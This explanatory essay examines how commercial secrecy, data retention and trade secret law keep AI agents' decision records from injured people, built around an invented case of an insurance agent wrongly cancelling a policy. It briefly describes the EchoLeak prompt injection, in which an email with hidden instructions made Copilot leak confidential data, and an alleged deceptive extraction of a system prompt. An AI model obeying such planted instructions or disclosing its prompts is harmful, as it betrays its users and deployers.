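# Why commercial incentives keep AI agents' internals hidden from the people they harm

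## What an agent records, and who holds the records

AI agents are systems that use an AI model to take actions through tools, over many steps, with limited human direction. Businesses use them to answer customers, write and run software, place orders and change entries in databases. An agent's mistake can therefore do direct damage, such as by sending a payment to the wrong account or losing a customer's booking. The person harmed will want to know why it happened, but the companies that built and ran the agent hold most of the evidence and often have commercial reasons not to share it.

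Several companies are usually involved in running an agent. The developer trains the model; OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the largest developers. Often a software vendor rents the model and builds it into a finished product, which it sells to the deployer. The deployer then uses the agent on customers, staff or the public. Secrecy among these companies explains only part of what injured people cannot find out. Some facts about an agent's behaviour are never recorded, and others are recorded in a form that no expert can yet interpret, so a court order to hand over logs may not produce an explanation of what the agent did.

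### One run, step by step

In an invented case, a car insurer lets customers manage their policies through a chat agent. The insurer bought the agent from a vendor, which built it on a developer's model accessed over the internet through an application programming interface (API). A customer with two cars on one policy writes that she has sold the older one and asks the agent to remove it. The agent cancels the whole policy. Eleven days later she knocks down a cyclist, and both of them learn that she has no insurance.

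The run might have gone like this:

1. The vendor's software assembles the model's input. First comes the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before any user's message. The vendor wrote some of it and the insurer added rules of its own, such as when to pass a customer to a human. The customer's message follows.
2. The software adds retrieved documents (her policy file, a page of the insurer's procedures) and agent memory, which is information an agent stores and reads back in later steps or sessions. The memory holds a note from March: she once asked what it would cost to leave.
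3. The model writes a chain of thought, the text a model produces as it reasons, before its answer or action.
4. The model issues a tool call, a structured request to look up her vehicles. The software runs the lookup and feeds the result back.
5. The model reasons again over that result and issues a second tool call, which cancels the policy.
6. The model writes a cheerful reply confirming that the change has gone through. The software may also save a new note to memory.

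The decision trace of a run is the ordered record of its inputs, reasoning, tool calls, results and outputs. An investigator would also want the exact model version and its settings, since different versions can act differently on the same input.

None of this is preserved automatically. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and companies to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Their list includes every read and write to memory, the origin of any outside data, which tools the agent used and which others it could have used, and the identity behind each action. In the insurance case, that last item would show whether the cancellation ran under the customer's own permissions or under a general service account. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that the input assembled for the model may exist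 only while the agent runs. If the vendor's software never saved it, nobody can later prove what the model had to work with. If the agent can overwrite its memory, the March note may also have changed by the time anyone looks.

### What each record can test

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a useful way to connect these records to causes. It borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from the final error back to the organisation behind it. For agents, it proposes three groups of causes.

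System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding (the code that passes inputs and outputs between model, user and tools). Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as a vague request, a broken tool, or a web page with planted instructions. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handled its inputs, and Ezell and colleagues sort them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. They use these labels for visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

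Any of the four kinds of cognitive error could have cancelled the policy, and the customer could not tell which one did. The model might have missed the second car in the lookup result. It might have noticed the car but treated "take it off" as a request to end the cover. It might have chosen to cancel the policy instead of amending it. Or it might have chosen the amendment but entered the wrong code.

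Ezell and colleagues match each record to the causes it can help test. System prompts and scaffolding logs help test for system factors, while user prompts, outside information and tool details help test for contextual factors. Among the activity logs, only the chain of thought, the model's responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps help test for system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors alike, so there is little evidence for cognitive errors. Without the chain of thought, an investigator has the actions, the timestamps and whatever can be learned by rerunning the model. The chain of thought is also imperfect evidence, because the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

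Ezell and colleagues tried the framework on a real vulnerability, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Security researchers had found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. From public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could establish that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email, but not how the filter worked. They also couldn't tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the planted commands from the user's requests or had identified them and complied anyway, two faults that would need different repairs.

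### Four holders

In the insurance case, four parties hold the records, and quite possibly none of them has the complete trace. The split below is typical, but contracts vary. An insurer that builds its own agent would also hold the vendor's share, while one that buys a fully hosted service might see little more than a dashboard.

| Record | Usual holder | Question it would settle |
|---|---|---|
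| System prompt | Vendor and insurer; the developer receives it with each request | Did the instructions treat the sale of a car as a cancellation? |
| Customer's messages | Customer, insurer and vendor; developer for a limited time | Did she ask to end the policy? |
| Retrieved documents | Insurer has the originals; vendor may have the copy sent to the model | Was the procedures page out of date? |
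| Agent memory | Vendor or insurer | Was the March note about leaving part of the input? |
| Chain of thought | Developer; vendor may have a summary and an encrypted copy | Does the reasoning mention the second car? |
| Tool calls and results | Vendor and insurer | Did the lookup return one car or two, and what exactly did the cancellation request contain? |
| Final reply | Customer, insurer and vendor; developer for a limited time | Did the agent tell her that her cover had ended? |
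| Scaffolding code and logs | Vendor | Did a confirmation check fail to run? |
| Model version and settings | Vendor and developer | Had the model changed that week, and can an investigator rerun the case? |
| Training records and change logs | Developer | Did a recent change make this kind of error more likely? |

### Reasoning the vendor pays for and cannot read

Unlike the other records in the table, the chain of thought is something the vendor pays for, roughly by the word, but never gets to read. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, states that no display setting returns the raw text. The vendor can request a summary, which a separate model writes, but current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return an empty field by default. Each reasoning block also carries an encrypted copy of the full text. The vendor's software has to send that copy back unchanged with the tool result,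 and Anthropic's server decrypts it so the model can continue from where it stopped. On several models, a request to reveal the reasoning in the ordinary answer may be refused.

OpenAI's terms are similar. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company bills for the tokens (fragments of text) a model generates while reasoning but doesn't show them, and it provides a summary only to customers who ask for one. The vendor sees how many tokens the model used and which effort level the vendor selected. OpenAI suggests low effort for customer support, so a vendor in the insurance case could have followed that advice, recorded the setting, and still not known what the model wrote before it cancelled the policy.

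Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, warns that trying to extract their raw reasoning by any means other than the summary setting may violate its acceptable use policy. It may throttle or suspend customers it catches doing so. Even with the setting on, Microsoft does not guarantee a summary for every step.

The technology does not require this arrangement, which owes a good deal to competition between developers. Anthropic's earlier guide *使用擴展思考進行構建* ("Building with extended thinking") says that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, returned its full reasoning. For Claude 4 models, Anthropic told customers who needed the full text "in rare cases" to contact its sales team. OpenAI also publishes gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks those who serve these models through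 one common type of API to return the raw chain of thought unless a request excludes it. It adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this feature "for the time being". If the vendor had built the insurance agent on gpt-oss, it could have kept the complete reasoning in its own logs.

### Thirty days, six years, or nothing

Developers also delete records over time. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets the same limit for inputs and outputs sent through its API, with exceptions for legal duties, separate agreements and enforcement of its usage policy. A wrongly cancelled car policy probably triggers none of these exceptions at the time. The customer learns of the problem on day eleven. If the insurer then takes three weeks to answer her complaint, the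 developer has most likely deleted its copy.

Some business customers arrange for the developer not to keep their prompts or the model's responses. Under OpenAI's zero data retention, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps neither once it has processed a request. Anthropic has similar arrangements for approved customers, but it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that flag possible misuse.

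Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to data retention in 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring retention for its "Mythos-class" models, even for organisations that had zero-retention workspaces. The period is 30 days for business customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI began testing a system that sends it a narrow safety signal while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. Under OpenAI's design, an injured person may need to seek records from the deployer or its vendor, which may have many, because OpenAI may have nothing readable to provide.

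How long records are kept also depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company keeps transcripts for six years by default when an agent runs on a user's machine in a workplace app such as Cowork or Claude Code. If a clerk at the insurer cancelled the policy with a desktop agent, Anthropic could have the transcript for six years, whereas it could have the data for 30 days if the policy was cancelled through the customer chat.

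These are the developers' retention periods. The vendor and the insurer set their own, subject to the law, and their logs may preserve something the developer has deleted. If the vendor saved the encrypted reasoning, that copy could outlast the original, and the developer might still be able to decrypt it months later. This is an inference from how the system works. Anthropic describes decryption only as a step in continuing a conversation and does not offer it to investigators.

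### The customer and the cyclist

The customer used the agent herself, so she has part of the record if she saved the chat or the insurer still displays it. The chat shows that she asked to remove one car and what the agent told her. That may be enough to get the policy reinstated, because an insurer that cancels cover against a customer's plain request has a weak position whatever happened inside the model. The chat will not help her show that the same fault affected hundreds of other customers, or that the vendor knew about it.

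People who use a developer's own consumer app have somewhat more control over their records. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that users can delete a conversation at any time, and that the company then removes it from its back-end storage within 30 days. Someone who deletes a conversation before noticing the harm may lose the best record of it.

The cyclist, as a third party, has no records. He never saw the chat and may not know that an agent cancelled the policy, let alone which vendor or model was behind it. A user who reports a problem to OpenAI can attach a conversation identifier, which, as Ezell and colleagues point out, lets the company find the matching logs, but the cyclist has no such identifier. He also has no contract with any of the companies, and the logs he would need contain another person's private dealings with her insurer, which gives the insurer a defensible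 reason to refuse him.

### Commercial and technical opacity

Even if the insurer relented and gave the cyclist everything it had, he might not understand it. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), an article about machine-learning systems such as spam filters, Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, identified three possible obstacles. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since reading code is a specialist skill. The third is that a machine-learning system optimises over so many variables at once that even someone with the code and the training to read it cannot break its workings down into steps a person can follow.

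Technical illiteracy is a real obstacle for the cyclist, who would struggle to read a log full of tool calls, but a paid expert witness can remove it. The other two obstacles are commercial opacity and technical opacity. Under commercial opacity, the information exists and could be understood, but a company withholds it because releasing it would harm its interests. Technical opacity means that the information was never recorded or that nobody can yet interpret it reliably. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a competent expert with full access to the companies' files could answer the question.

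For most rows of the table, the expert could find the answer by opening a file, for example to check whether the lookup returned one car or two. It is harder to establish why the model went on to cancel the policy when its input listed both cars. The chain of thought might help, and while the developer withholds it, that part of the problem is commercial. Beyond that, even the developer may be guessing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it excessively flattering. The company had the training records, the change logs and the model itself, but its explanation, which Ezell and colleagues quote, was that changes which "had looked beneficial individually" may have combined to cause the problem.

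Missing logs are hard to classify. If the vendor never recorded the assembled input, the gap counts as technical opacity, because no disclosure order can fill it. Yet saving the input might have cost very little, and the vendor may have chosen not to in order to save on storage or promise its clients more privacy. Zero data retention raises the same difficulty. It keeps the developer's staff from reading the customer's conversations, which she might well want, but it also leaves the developer with no records to produce when she asks why her policy disappeared.

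## How trade secret law keeps prompts and logs from injured people

Suppose the vendor in the insurance case did keep its logs. The cyclist writes to ask for them, and the vendor replies that they are trade secrets. That answer may be right, partly right or wrong, but he can't tell which without reading the logs.

### What counts as a trade secret

A company gets a patent by applying to a government office and publishing its invention, but it gets a trade secret mostly by keeping the information secret. No office keeps a register of trade secrets, and nobody checks whether information qualifies as one until someone disputes it.

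In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets. The definition of a trade secret in the U.S. Code (2021) can cover almost any business or technical information, including methods, procedures and code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have independent economic value because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western US, requires that the information be "actually secret", so an owner's claim of secrecy is not enough.

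The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The preamble excludes trivial information and treats information as commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's "business or financial interests". The same passage also calls for a "legitimate interest" in confidentiality, and avoiding blame is unlikely to qualify. Without that requirement, the passage would cover almost any embarrassing record, including a log proving that an insurer's AI agent cancelled the wrong policy, since disclosing it would harm the insurer's finances.

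Lawmakers had a serious reason for protecting trade secrets. According to the preamble to the European Union's directive, companies need to earn a return on the know-how they invest in, and small firms rely on secrecy even more than large ones. AI companies may have few alternatives. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers attribute the rise in such suits partly to how little other legal protection AI technology has.

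Both laws mainly let a company sue someone who wrongly takes, uses or reveals its secret. Neither gives the company a general right to withhold evidence from a court, and the EU directive leaves in place any rule that requires disclosure of trade secrets to the public or the authorities. So the vendor can usually turn down the cyclist's letter because nothing yet obliges it to answer him, not because trade secret law entitles it to refuse.

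### Why broad claims cost little

Trade secret protection ends once competitors know the secret, and no court can restore it. The vendor's lawyer therefore has good reason to mark the whole log confidential. Sending it to a stranger without conditions could end the protection for any valuable material it contains. If the vendor routinely hands out logs, a rival could also cite that practice later as proof that the vendor never took reasonable measures to keep them secret. Marking too much will probably lead only to a dispute, some months later, about removing the label.

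The penalties for abusing trade secret law apply to companies that sue. A US court can make a company pay the other side's legal fees if it brought a trade secret claim in bad faith. The EU directive calls for courts to be able to act against "manifestly unfounded" applications meant to delay or intimidate. The vendor in the insurance case has only answered a letter, so these penalties don't apply to it.

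Even in a trade secret lawsuit, a US court may not order the disclosure of anything the owner "asserts to be a trade secret" until the owner has had a chance to explain in a sealed filing why it wants the information kept confidential, according to the federal statute as reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. This precaution is reasonable because a judge cannot undo a disclosure, but the owner gets that chance even if its claim is weak.

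It is hard to measure how often companies claim too much secrecy, because no judge examines a claim that persuades the injured person to give up. Claims made to regulators, such as Tesla's over its crash reports, leave more records.

### How the claim spread to criminal trials

Some of the hardest fights over secret software have come in criminal cases where defendants wanted to examine a program the state was using against them.

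Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. At sentencing, the judge had a report from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated Loomis a high risk. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, treated its method of weighing the factors as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without seeing how the program had calculated it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, partly because he could check the program's inputs and see its scores, and partly because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it required future reports to warn judges that the company's secrecy prevented disclosure of how the program weighed its factors.

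Loomis could therefore correct a wrong entry in his own file, but he could not find out whether the formula was any good.

Many US states also have a rule of evidence called the trade secret privilege, which lets an owner refuse to reveal a secret in court. Law professor Rebecca Wexler's 2018 article *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* argues that this privilege should not exist in criminal trials. Defendants are rarely business competitors, and they want the software's code so they can challenge the evidence. Trade secret law forbids wrongful taking, so a privilege that withholds code from someone with a lawful use for it gives the company more protection than trade secret law does. Courts can address the remaining risk with protective orders, which limit who may see the records and how they may use them.

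Three years later, a court in New Jersey came close to her position in practice, though it kept the privilege. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City, prosecutors used TrueAllele, a program that interprets small or mixed DNA samples, to link Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the source code. Mark Perlin, TrueAllele's co-founder and the state's expert witness, replied that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors would profit from seeing his. The trial judge refused the request. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division reversed that decision and ordered disclosure of the code, bug reports, change logs and test records under a protective order.

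By then eighteen courts had refused to allow independent review of TrueAllele's code. Several had followed a 2012 Pennsylvania ruling, *Commonwealth v. Foley*. In that case the court accepted Perlin's view that published validation studies were enough, and did not mention that he had worked on both of the studies then available. The New Jersey judges called this line of rulings a "house of cards". None of the earlier courts had examined whether the code correctly implemented its intended method.

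New York City's experience was the best evidence that disclosing source code mattered. The city's medical examiner had used its own DNA program, FST, in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered the release of its code, reviewers found that it dropped some data from its calculations without telling the user, which tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The New Jersey court also cited STRmix, a competitor of Cybergenetics' TrueAllele, but that example is weaker. The judges wrote in one place that analysts found errors after STRmix had to reveal its code, and in another that ordinary testing had found them first. STRmix (2021) publicly disputed what several briefs in the case had said about it. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that the prosecutor's office also complained of "incorrect information" when it asked the court to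 reconsider.

The company had offered to let Pickett's expert look at the code. By the time of the appeal, the two sides disagreed mostly about the conditions.

| Condition | Company's and prosecutors' terms | Defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Taking notes | By hand only | Notes, excerpts and screenshots for the expert's report |
| Using software on the code | Expert could not compile or run it | Expert could use whatever software was necessary |
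| Penalty for a breach | Automatic $1 million, even for negligence, backed by $3 million of insurance | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful violations |
| People with an interest in competing software | Barred | Barred |

TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. Perlin estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read it all, and the court took this as proof that inspecting the code with pen and paper was not a real review. The court also found no other court that had imposed terms as rigid as the company's. A model order used in northern California, where technology companies fight high-value patent cases, sets no automatic payment for a breach and lets experts print parts of the code.

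*Pickett* will only partly help the cyclist. The judges relied on a criminal defendant's constitutional right to a fair trial, which someone suing for damages does not have. But they also noted that civil courts across the US often make companies disclose source code under protective orders, so an AI vendor would struggle to argue that these orders cannot protect its secrets.

### Is a system prompt a trade secret?

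No court has settled whether a system prompt can be a trade secret, although one company spent most of two years in a lawsuit that might have settled it. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool that answers doctors' medical questions, sued a rival, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to get into the tool and then trying to make it reveal its system prompt. In its complaint, OpenEvidence quoted Pathway's co-founder as wanting the "full prompt with exemplars", meaning the worked examples that guide a model's answers. It also called the system prompt "a proprietary and extremely valuable asset", as quoted by JD Supra, a legal commentary site.

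A good system prompt could meet the test for value because it may take months of trial and error to write, and a competitor could copy it in seconds. It is less clear whether the prompt is secret. Pathway (2025) argued for dismissal on the grounds that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret. According to JD Supra, Pathway also argued that questioning a publicly available tool is lawful reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. EU law also generally allows reverse engineering. WIPO lists testing a publicly available product among the lawful ways of acquiring a secret.

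Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, contrasts system prompts with ordinary software, which is normally sold in a form from which the original source code is very hard to recover. The code can therefore stay secret after the program goes on sale, whereas a system prompt is plain text that a user may be able to get just by asking. Troutman (2025), a column by lawyers, asks whether details that a model gives out freely can still be a trade secret. OpenEvidence's best answer was that it had built in safeguards and Pathway had used deception to get past them, so the model hadn't given the details out freely.

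Doximity, which OpenEvidence was suing separately over similar allegations, then bought Pathway. In October 2025 OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit, keeping the right to raise the allegations again, and said it would pursue them against Doximity, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports. OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, soon afterwards, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

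OpenEvidence also dropped its trade secret claim in the remaining case, the one against Doximity. It continued with claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, which a judge allowed to proceed in January 2026. The companies settled in October 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*). *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026) adds that they asked the court to dismiss all claims permanently, and that OpenEvidence was facing a deadline to hand over important communications of its own. No ruling in these cases therefore contradicts a vendor that calls its prompt a trade secret.

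### One customer's record

The vendor in the insurance case has a fair trade secret claim to its general design, meaning the system prompt, the scaffolding code and the instructions for each tool. These work the same way for every customer, and a competitor could use them. Its claim to the record of a single run is much weaker. The New Jersey judges used a definition of a trade secret as information that gives a business an "advantage over competitors", and a rival insurer gains no advantage from learning that a lookup returned two cars and that the agent cancelled the policy anyway. Part of the record also appears in the customer's own chat.

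An agent's memory may or may not qualify as a trade secret. The vendor's collected notes on thousands of customers resemble a customer list, and the EU directive names information on customers as something businesses commonly keep secret. The vendor has a weaker claim to the March note that one driver asked what it would cost to leave, because the note is worth little to anyone else and the information came from her.

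A complete trace records what the agent did, but it also contains the system prompt, so a vendor can truthfully say that releasing it would expose the design. The vendor could black out the prompt and any internal procedures and release the rest. A competitor with thousands of such traces might still learn a good deal about the agent, but the cyclist needs only one. Pickett's lawyers made a similar separation when they asked for the testing and error records from his own case and the laboratory's file separately from the source code.

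The redacted trace would show the cyclist what the agent did, but it might not show why, just as seeing his own answers did not help Loomis test the formula. If the insurer instructed the agent to treat the sale of a car as a cancellation, the proof is in the system prompt. The cyclist would have to go to court to get the prompt, because the insurer has a stronger secrecy claim over it than over the trace.

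### The cyclist's request, step by step

The details vary by country and by court. In the US, the request might go like this:

1. The cyclist asks for the records. The companies can read what they hold, and he sees nothing new. He may repeat in public anything he already knows, and the customer may show people her chat.

2. The vendor claims secrecy. Still only the companies see the records, unless the vendor offers him a look under a non-disclosure agreement, in which case the agreement decides what he may say. If he refuses to sign, he can tell a newspaper that the vendor would not release the log. An employee of the vendor who suspects that it broke the law has one protected route. The US statute gives immunity to a person who passes a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation. That immunity does not cover sending the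 log to the cyclist or to a newspaper. The preamble to the EU directive is more generous, and says that protection should not extend to disclosures that reveal relevant wrongdoing and serve the public interest.

3. The cyclist sues, and a judge reviews the claim. In New Jersey, the company must first show good cause to treat the information as secret. In a criminal case, the burden then moves to the defendant to show a sufficient need for it. *Pickett* lists what the judge should consider: whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert; how specific it is; how the court could protect the company's property; and anything unusual about the case. A civil judge would weigh similar things, and may read the log in private before deciding. The cyclist still hasn't seen it. He may repeat what the lawyers say in open court, but not what is in the sealed filings.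 (In the EU, when someone asks for an explanation of an automated decision, the Dun & Bradstreet judgment of 2025 leaves this weighing to a court or data protection authority.)

4. The judge issues a protective order, and the vendor hands over the records. The cyclist's lawyer and expert can now read them, and perhaps run the agent again. He may not be able to read them himself, because many US orders reserve the most sensitive material for "attorneys' eyes only". He may say whether he won and repeat whatever the court makes public. He may not publish the log, and his lawyer usually may not use it in anyone else's case.

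The last step can be fair to these two parties, because the vendor keeps its design away from rivals and the cyclist's expert can test what the agent did. Pickett's lawyers offered to use the TrueAllele material only for his defence and to file it under seal. US judges already handle AI records this way, as one did with OpenAI's chat logs in a copyright case.

The bargain helps other people much less. If the same fault cancelled other customers' policies, the cyclist's lawyer may know but be unable to tell them. If the vendor settles before trial, there may be no public finding. The next person hit by an uninsured driver would have to start again by writing to the vendor, and could get the same reply.

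## How competition leads companies to hide reasoning and prompts

Even a vendor that wanted to help the cyclist couldn't give him the chain of thought, because the developer never supplied a readable copy. Developers withhold that text from their own paying customers largely to prevent distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Trade secret law doesn't require them to withhold it.

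### Why the working is worth more than the answer

Companies often distil their own models, using a large model to train a smaller one that costs less to run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used its R1 model to train much smaller ones that anyone can download. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this authorised distillation. In adversarial distillation, an outsider uses a model's outputs to train another, often in breach of the developer's terms of use.

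A small sum in Anthropic's guide for programmers shows what the outsider gains from the reasoning. The question asks for the largest number that divides both 1071 and 462, and the answer is 21. A student model that trains on the answer learns only that these two numbers go with 21. The working is more useful:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21

Each line divides the previous divisor by the previous remainder, until the remainder is zero. A student model that trains on thousands of these worked examples can learn the procedure and apply it to numbers it has never seen. It also gets more practice from each example, because a language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text. The answer "21" alone gives it almost nothing to predict, while the working gives it dozens of fragments that follow from one another. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*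 (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that training on step-by-step reasoning substantially outperforms training on final answers alone.

Competition also gives companies a reason to hide the rest of an agent's decision trace. The Frontier Model Forum lists coding and tool use by agents among the abilities that rivals try to copy, because a rival may want to copy how an agent completes a whole task, as well as how it reasons. A large collection of tool calls and results would therefore have some value to a competitor, even if each one concerns a routine change to a car insurance policy.

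What a student model learns depends partly on how many outputs the outsider can collect, and the cyclist is asking for only one. But a developer can't easily make an exception for him, because it runs the same service for all its customers, and the Forum concedes that distillers' requests can look like those of honest users.

### What US agencies accused six Chinese companies of

The developers' fear has some basis. In February 2026, according to the law and policy journal Just Security, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fake accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google described similar attempts on its Gemini models.

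The US government made a broader accusation in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. DeepSeek particularly targeted reasoning, and Alibaba's targets included customer service dialogue, which is the insurance agent's job.

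China rejected these accusations. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that its foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions. The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. Chen and Li (2026) add that the advisory offered no evidence, in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*.

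Researchers outside Moonshot share the Chinese government's complaint about evidence. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that they pointed to a lack of proof when US officials accused the company in July of building its Kimi K3 model this way. The September advisory has more detail, but some of it is odd. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away. Under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, training on the outputs of an open model with a permissive licence is authorised.

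Better evidence that the practice is widespread comes from Chinese sources. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train domestic ones. Reuters also notes that distillation is not illegal. Developers may rely so heavily on hiding the text partly because they can't count on courts to stop the copying.

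### From a stated reason to an encrypted field

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it was fairly open about why it hid the raw chain of thought from users. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes the company's explanation that it made the decision after weighing "user experience, competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other developers from training on reasoning that OpenAI had invested in. Because he builds software on these models, he was unhappy with the decision.

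DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, shows its full reasoning. According to *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025), OpenAI had hidden the full steps of o1 and o3-mini partly for competitive reasons, and the summaries it gave users were sometimes wrong. Within weeks of R1's release, OpenAI was showing more of o3-mini's reasoning, though still not the raw text. The timing suggests that DeepSeek's openness pushed OpenAI to reveal more, so competition doesn't always favour secrecy. A challenger can win users and researchers by showing its model's reasoning, while the market leader has more to lose from being copied.

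| Released | Model | What customers could read |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1 | A summary, in ChatGPT |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Full reasoning |
| January 2025 | OpenAI o3-mini | A summary, which OpenAI expanded in February |
| February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Full reasoning |
| May 2025 | First Claude 4 models | A summary; full text only through Anthropic's sales team |
| August 2025 | OpenAI gpt-oss | Full reasoning, for whoever runs the model |
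| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Nothing by default; a summary on request |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Nothing by default; a summary on request |

Anthropic restricted access later but has since gone further. *Extended thinking*, its guide from August 2025, describes the change from full reasoning to summaries with the Claude 4 models. A year later, *Preserved thinking* announced tighter rules on how customers' software may send saved reasoning back to the model. The rules apply to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 on several other models. Anthropic says that it encrypts the reasoning to prevent distillation and that the new rules make distillation harder.

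OpenAI's current documentation describes a similar arrangement, in which the customer's software passes the reasoning along as an opaque item. In late 2025, Google's guide to its Gemini models also described providing summaries of the model's thoughts along with an encrypted version.

OpenAI has become less forthcoming about why it hides its models' reasoning. Its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* tells programmers that users see only summaries "for safety" and doesn't mention competitors. Sean Goedecke, another software developer, doesn't object to OpenAI keeping the reasoning secret. But he finds it "a bit underhanded" that the company promoted a new interface as faster and easier when, in his view, the interface existed to work around the hidden reasoning.

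Zhang and colleagues question how well hiding reasoning traces protects a model's abilities. The US agencies' lists give some support to that doubt, because they include models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, whose developers already showed customers only summaries of the models' reasoning.

### What the vendor can't find out

If the vendor in the insurance case investigated in good faith, it would have the customer's message, the lookup that returned two cars, and the request that cancelled the policy. It would want to know how the model interpreted the lookup result before sending that request.

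A vendor has readable reasoning in its logs only if it switched summaries on before the accident. If it uses OpenAI's models, it may first have to verify its organisation, according to the company's guide to reasoning models. In June 2026, Patrick McCanna, a user of Anthropic's coding agent, opened the session logs on his own machine and found only a 600-character encrypted signature where he expected the model's reasoning. He advised others to know this "before you promise anyone an audit trail".

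If the vendor did switch summaries on, they may help show what went wrong. A line such as "the customer is leaving, so I will end the policy" would suggest that the model misunderstood her request. But a summary that never mentions the second car is ambiguous, because the model may have missed the car or the summariser may have left it out. Summaries omit a lot. Zhang and colleagues found that those from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini were typically about a quarter as long as the reasoning behind them.

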